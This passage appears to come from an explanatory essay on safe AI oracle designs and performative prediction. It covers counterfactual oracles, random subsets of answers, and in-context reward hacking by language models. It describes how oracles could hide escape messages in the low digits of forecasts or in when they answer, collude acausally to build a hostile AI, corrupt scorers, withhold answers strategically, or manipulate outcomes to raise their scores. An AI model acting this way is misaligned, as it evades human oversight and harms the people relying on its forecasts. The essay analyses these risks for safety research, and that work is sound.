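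Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the first case safe, but checking isn't quite enough. The second oracle may know the first half and can choose among 32 endings. If the honest first half begins a dangerous message, the second oracle will finish it. With one dangerous message among the 1,024, and every honest first half equally likely, this happens one time in 32. If each first half has one dangerous ending, the second oracle will always complete a dangerous message. So the users must be confident that five more bits are safe whatever they have already read. Maximal leakage requires the same of answers to adaptive queries.

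A question that splits into checkable parts is also easier for people to answer without an oracle. They could open the clicking lock in at most 64 tries, compared with up to 1,024 for the other lock. The oracle is still useful if each try takes months, as it might when the question is which experiment to run.

### An answer that nobody reads

The *counterfactual oracle* has no limit on the length of its answers. Its reward comes only from answers that nobody sees:

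1. The users ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of an erasure is small, say 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the users read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

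If o is the answer and F is the true value, the accuracy score could be −(F − o)². The oracle maximizes its expected score by answering with the average value of F *given that the draw erases the answer*. An answer that tricks users into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because they read it only when the reward is zero.

Users have to plan for the erasures as carefully as for the answers they will read. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, the reply is useful only if they would test the treatment after an erasure, because the automated system needs a result to score the reply against.

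Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased and nobody saw it, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the prediction was published, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

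For example, a company that would earn 6 without a forecast earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 once the oracle publishes a forecast of 6. For its published forecast to come true, the oracle would have had to forecast 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. By the same formula, a perfectly trained oracle's published forecasts have an average squared error of about 19 over the 26 companies, or a typical miss of 4.4.

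The design avoids steering the world by giving answers about a different world. This is fine for a health agency that wants to know how many people an epidemic would kill if nobody got a warning, but much less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will earn.

### Asking again after an erasure

When the draw erases an answer, users will want to ask another oracle the same question. This can break the design. If the first oracle anticipates the second question, its prediction of a world where nobody reads *its* answer will include people who read the second oracle's answer.

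Suppose the users asking about the company that would earn 6 allow themselves one more try after an erasure. The second oracle has no successor, so it predicts 6, and the users almost certainly publish this, which raises the profit to 7.8. The first oracle therefore predicts about 7.8. If the users keep asking until they get an answer they can read, every oracle predicts 10.5, the forecast that comes true when published. Erasures are still rare, but oracles are rewarded only when their answers are erased, so changing what happens after an erasure changes every answer.

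Users therefore have to accept that some questions will go unanswered. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would accept this, because they will probably rephrase the question and ask again. A reader of the forum LessWrong suggested having the oracle assume that nobody would read any of its future answers either. Armstrong replied that every answer would then describe an extremely unlikely world containing a very frustrated user. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, five in a row will be erased only once in 10 billion times.

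Other people's oracles cause the same problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each forecast excludes its own effect but includes the effect of the rival's forecast. If the two companies instead asked about the profit in the earlier example, and the public reacted the same way to either forecast, both oracles would predict about 10.4, almost the self-confirming value. The companies could avoid this by agreeing to share one random draw that erased both answers together.

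### Objections, and messages passed between oracles

In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter mainly objected that the design moves the problem to the automated scorer. An extremely capable oracle might find an answer that corrupts the scorer, and nobody would notice because nobody reads erased answers. Another participant suggested a very simple scorer that only measures the distance between the answer and data collected without looking at the answer. An attacker would have much less to exploit, but users would still have to build a scorer and a computer that a superintelligence can't break into.

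A second worry was that an untrained oracle tries answers almost at random and users would read 99% of them, so it might produce an escape message by accident. The reply was that nothing in the reward favors such messages, so the chance is tiny. That seems right for long messages, which have to be very specific to persuade anyone.

The requirement that the oracle care only about the current question is harder to meet. Armstrong argues that designers can meet it by choosing a reward that ends with the episode. But Rubi and Johannes point out that choosing a reward doesn't determine what a trained system pursues. If training answers don't affect later questions, an oracle that cares about one answer and an oracle that cares about all its future answers would behave identically in training. They think training may well usually produce the safer kind, but they know of no way to guarantee or test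 for this.

One objection to counterfactual oracles came up in the comments on *Contest*, a post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. Suppose a hostile AI will take over tomorrow, and today a counterfactual oracle has to predict a share price for the day after. Once in control, the hostile AI can reward the oracle by setting the price to match its prediction. It could offer this reward for answers that would lead people to build the hostile AI sooner if they read them. If the forecast periods of several oracles overlap, each can pass the message to an earlier one, and the hostile AI could arrive long before it otherwise would have.

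Armstrong first replied that such a chain could only speed up the arrival of a hostile AI that was coming anyway. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, he conceded that oracles could also create one themselves, if they can predict each other's reasoning well enough to cooperate without communicating. Two counterfactual oracles are enough, with each hiding in its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other. It would take more low-bandwidth oracles, because each could supply only a small piece of the design.

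Low-bandwidth oracles that answer one after another can cooperate on a message without predicting each other. Armstrong notes that ordinary reasoning about cause and effect is enough if each oracle can see the earlier answers and expects a reward from the finished message. This simpler kind of cooperation fails if the oracles answer simultaneously and in isolation.

All of this assumes oracles far more capable than users need for most forecasts. The oracles would also need somewhere to hide the message, and Armstrong suggested the least significant digits of a forecast. A three-digit number carries only about 10 bits, so rounding the answers would make hiding a message much harder. The participants also proposed using only short forecasts, leaving gaps between forecast periods, and suspending all oracles for N days whenever the draw erases an N-day forecast. The gaps would require every oracle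 owner to cooperate, and owners would be tempted to cheat because longer forecasts are more valuable.

### Accepting only a random subset of answers

Another proposal on LessWrong lets an untrusted oracle give long answers but randomly discards most of the possible answers. It applies to tasks where many answers are acceptable and a computer can check each one, such as designing a protein that folds into a given shape.

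The users randomly draw a *hash function*, a rule that assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1 as if by lottery. They then accept only answers whose number is 0. Let S be the number of good-enough answers and D the number of those that are secretly dangerous. The chance that even one dangerous answer survives the lottery is at most

D / m,

and the chance that no good-enough answer survives is less than m / S. If there are a trillion good-enough answers, a thousand of them are dangerous, and m is a million, the first chance is at most 0.1% and the second is below one in a million. About a million good-enough answers should remain for the oracle to choose from.

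The guarantee weakens as users ask more questions. If each question gets a fresh hash function, the limits on the risk add up, so a hundred questions with a 0.1% limit each have a combined limit of 10%, and a thousand have no guarantee. Users also have to count an answer as dangerous if it is harmless alone but completes something the oracle began earlier, as with the two five-bit halves.

Nobody knows D or S in practice, so m is largely a guess. If the oracle returns nothing, the users may conclude that m is too high and lower it. An oracle that deliberately withholds its answers could wait until m falls to 1,000, when the limit on the risk is 100%. One commenter observed that an oracle can also send information by choosing when to answer, at a rate of one bit per question, or a kilobyte over 8,000 questions.

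The longest argument was about whether dangerous answers are rare. The proposal's author reasoned in *bits of optimization*, which measure how selective a choice is. Picking one of the best 1,000 answers out of a million takes about 10 bits. The author argued that a plan to take over the world must be extremely selective, so very few answers can contain one.

A critic replied that many dangerous plans need no such selection. Suppose users ask for a cure for cancer, and the oracle returns a sensible research plan that stores its results in a popular database. If that database has a well-known default password that nobody changes, outsiders can copy the oracle's files within hours. The critic added that even one bit of choice could be enough, because an oracle that had to choose between two respectable databases could pick the one that people often fail to secure.

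The reply was that the proposal doesn't let the oracle choose one *important* bit. It lets the oracle choose between two complete plans that the lottery has picked, and two random plans will almost never differ in only the database. Both sides have a point, and the limit for best-of-n selection shows how they fit together. If a share q of good-enough answers is dangerous, an oracle with b bits of choice can pick from about 2^b random ones, so the chance that it can find a dangerous one is at most

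2^b · q.

In the first example, q is one in a billion and b is about 20, which gives the same 0.1% as before. But if half of all sensible plans use the insecure database, q is 50%. One bit then raises the chance of a dangerous plan from 50% to 75%, but the risk was already serious before the oracle chose anything. Bits of optimization limit how much an oracle can multiply a risk, but they don't measure the risk itself. The author accepted that ordinary oversights would remain, but thought people could deal with those more easily than with a superintelligent opponent. Another commenter expected dangerous answers to be common for any task important enough to change the world's prospects.

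### Retraining on a world that reacts

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, most prediction systems learn from what happened *after* people saw the predictions. Privacy budgets can still hold when data respond to earlier answers, but a model that keeps learning from such data may never stabilize. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reviews the theory of this problem, which Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020 as *performative prediction*.

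Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results when people use that model. In each round, the developer collects data from D(θₜ) and trains the next model, θₜ₊₁, to minimize average loss on that data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it this way returns the same model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

- ε, how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit;
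- β, how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to a change in the data or the model;
- γ, the minimum curvature of the loss, which determines how firmly it holds the model near the best fit.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β,

as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the theorem. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the company example ε is 0.6, and a forecaster that starts at 6 and always predicts the last observed profit goes

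6 → 7.8 → 8.9 → 9.5 → … → 10.5,

with the remaining gap shrinking by 40% each time. If the public reacted twice as strongly, ε would be 1.2 and the forecasts would go 6, 11.4, 17.9, 25.7 and upward without limit.

The theorem needs a loss with a single well-defined minimum in the parameters, which neural networks don't usually have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves a version for neural networks by analyzing the model's predictions instead of its parameters, but this version needs a stricter limit on how much a small change in the predictions can change the data.

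Neither version covers a decision with a sharp cutoff. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and 20% die. Retrained on that result, the model predicts 20%, the patients lose the care, and 90% die. The predictions can alternate like this forever because no single prediction is stable.

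Farina and Perdomo found a way to guarantee stability however the world reacts. The developer runs a *no-regret* algorithm, whose average loss ends up close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and then picks at random from all the models the algorithm has produced. No single model would have done noticeably better on average over the data that this random choice creates.

### Stable or accurate, and still harmful

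Stability only means that the predictions fit the data they produce. In the hospital, a stable mixture would predict just under 70% for five patients in seven and just over 70% for the other two. The average death rate would be exactly 70%, so the predictions would look calibrated, even though the death rate would be 20% if every patient got the extra care.

A system optimized directly for accuracy would do even worse. Its most accurate option is to predict exactly 70%, which doesn't trigger the extra care, so 90% of the patients die. That prediction is off by 20 points, but any prediction that saves the patients is off by at least 50. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the two goals can also conflict in the other direction. The only stable model can be the one with the *highest* loss on the data it produces.

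When more than one forecast can come true, the oracle's first forecast may determine the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Under their formula for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that each leads to a bank run with the predicted probability. If the AI repeatedly updates its forecast to the probability that the last one produced, a first forecast of 59% eventually falls to 10% and one of 61% rises to 90%, so a two-point difference could determine whether the bank survives.

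Rewarding the AI for accuracy doesn't make it choose any of these three values. Scoring rules normally encourage honesty, but they also give higher scores when the outcome is easier to predict. Under the standard quadratic score, the AI does best in this example by forecasting a run with 100% certainty. Publishing that forecast makes the true probability about 95%, so the AI gets a better score by helping to destroy the bank, even though its forecast is slightly wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that score-maximizing forecasts are generally not self-consistent. If there is a limit on how strongly people react, a specially chosen scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes for questions with two possible outcomes, but no scoring rule can do this for questions with more than two.

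Hudson proposes asking two or more oracles and scoring each by how much better it predicts than the others. In the hospital example, each oracle predicts the death rate both with and without extra care. A single oracle would score best by exaggerating the risk with extra care. The hospital would then withhold the care and 90% of patients would die, which is easier to predict than a 20% death rate. With two oracles, an easier outcome helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. If one exaggerates, the other can score higher by predicting accurately. Hudson proves that the hospital chooses the best action whenever the oracles are in equilibrium. In experiments in a toy environment, training on this score also removed manipulation that the models had already learned.

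The main proof assumes that all the oracles know the true probabilities. The method also removes only the incentives that come from the score, so two oracles that both expected to gain from being released could still cooperate to bring it about.

### Language models in loops

This kind of feedback can also occur within a single conversation. Suppose a company asks a language model to write an advertisement, reports how many people clicked on it, and asks for a better version. The model's parameters don't change, but each new draft responds to the results of earlier ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a model can learn to exploit a reward this way while in use. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey that cites Pan and colleagues (2024), calls this *in-context reward hacking* and says it arises in loops where the same model writes and judges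 the drafts.

Testing each answer individually can miss the problem completely. If the company's filter rejects any draft whose exaggeration is more than 5% greater than the previous draft's, 20 drafts can all pass while the exaggeration grows by a factor of 2.65. Comparing each draft with the first one would catch this, but only if the filter keeps the first draft and the loop doesn't restart in a new conversation.

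*COBALT* (2026) tested language models that revise code in response to test results. The researchers deliberately made some of the tests wrong. The models could change only their code, not the tests, and even the latest ones showed considerable in-context reward hacking. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behavior but left a significant amount of it. A benchmark that grades only the first draft would not reveal it, because the harm comes from how the model responds to bad feedback.

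Rewarding a chatbot for one reply at a time can also make the whole conversation worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that optimizing over many turns didn't solve this. A chatbot trained on conversations with a simulated user improved at first on a separate evaluation, MindEval, then declined while its reward kept rising. It had picked up some of the same tricks as a chatbot trained on single replies, such as asking several questions at once and offering the user a set of options. One reply like that may look attentive, and a grader who sees only that reply can't tell that the chatbot does it every time.
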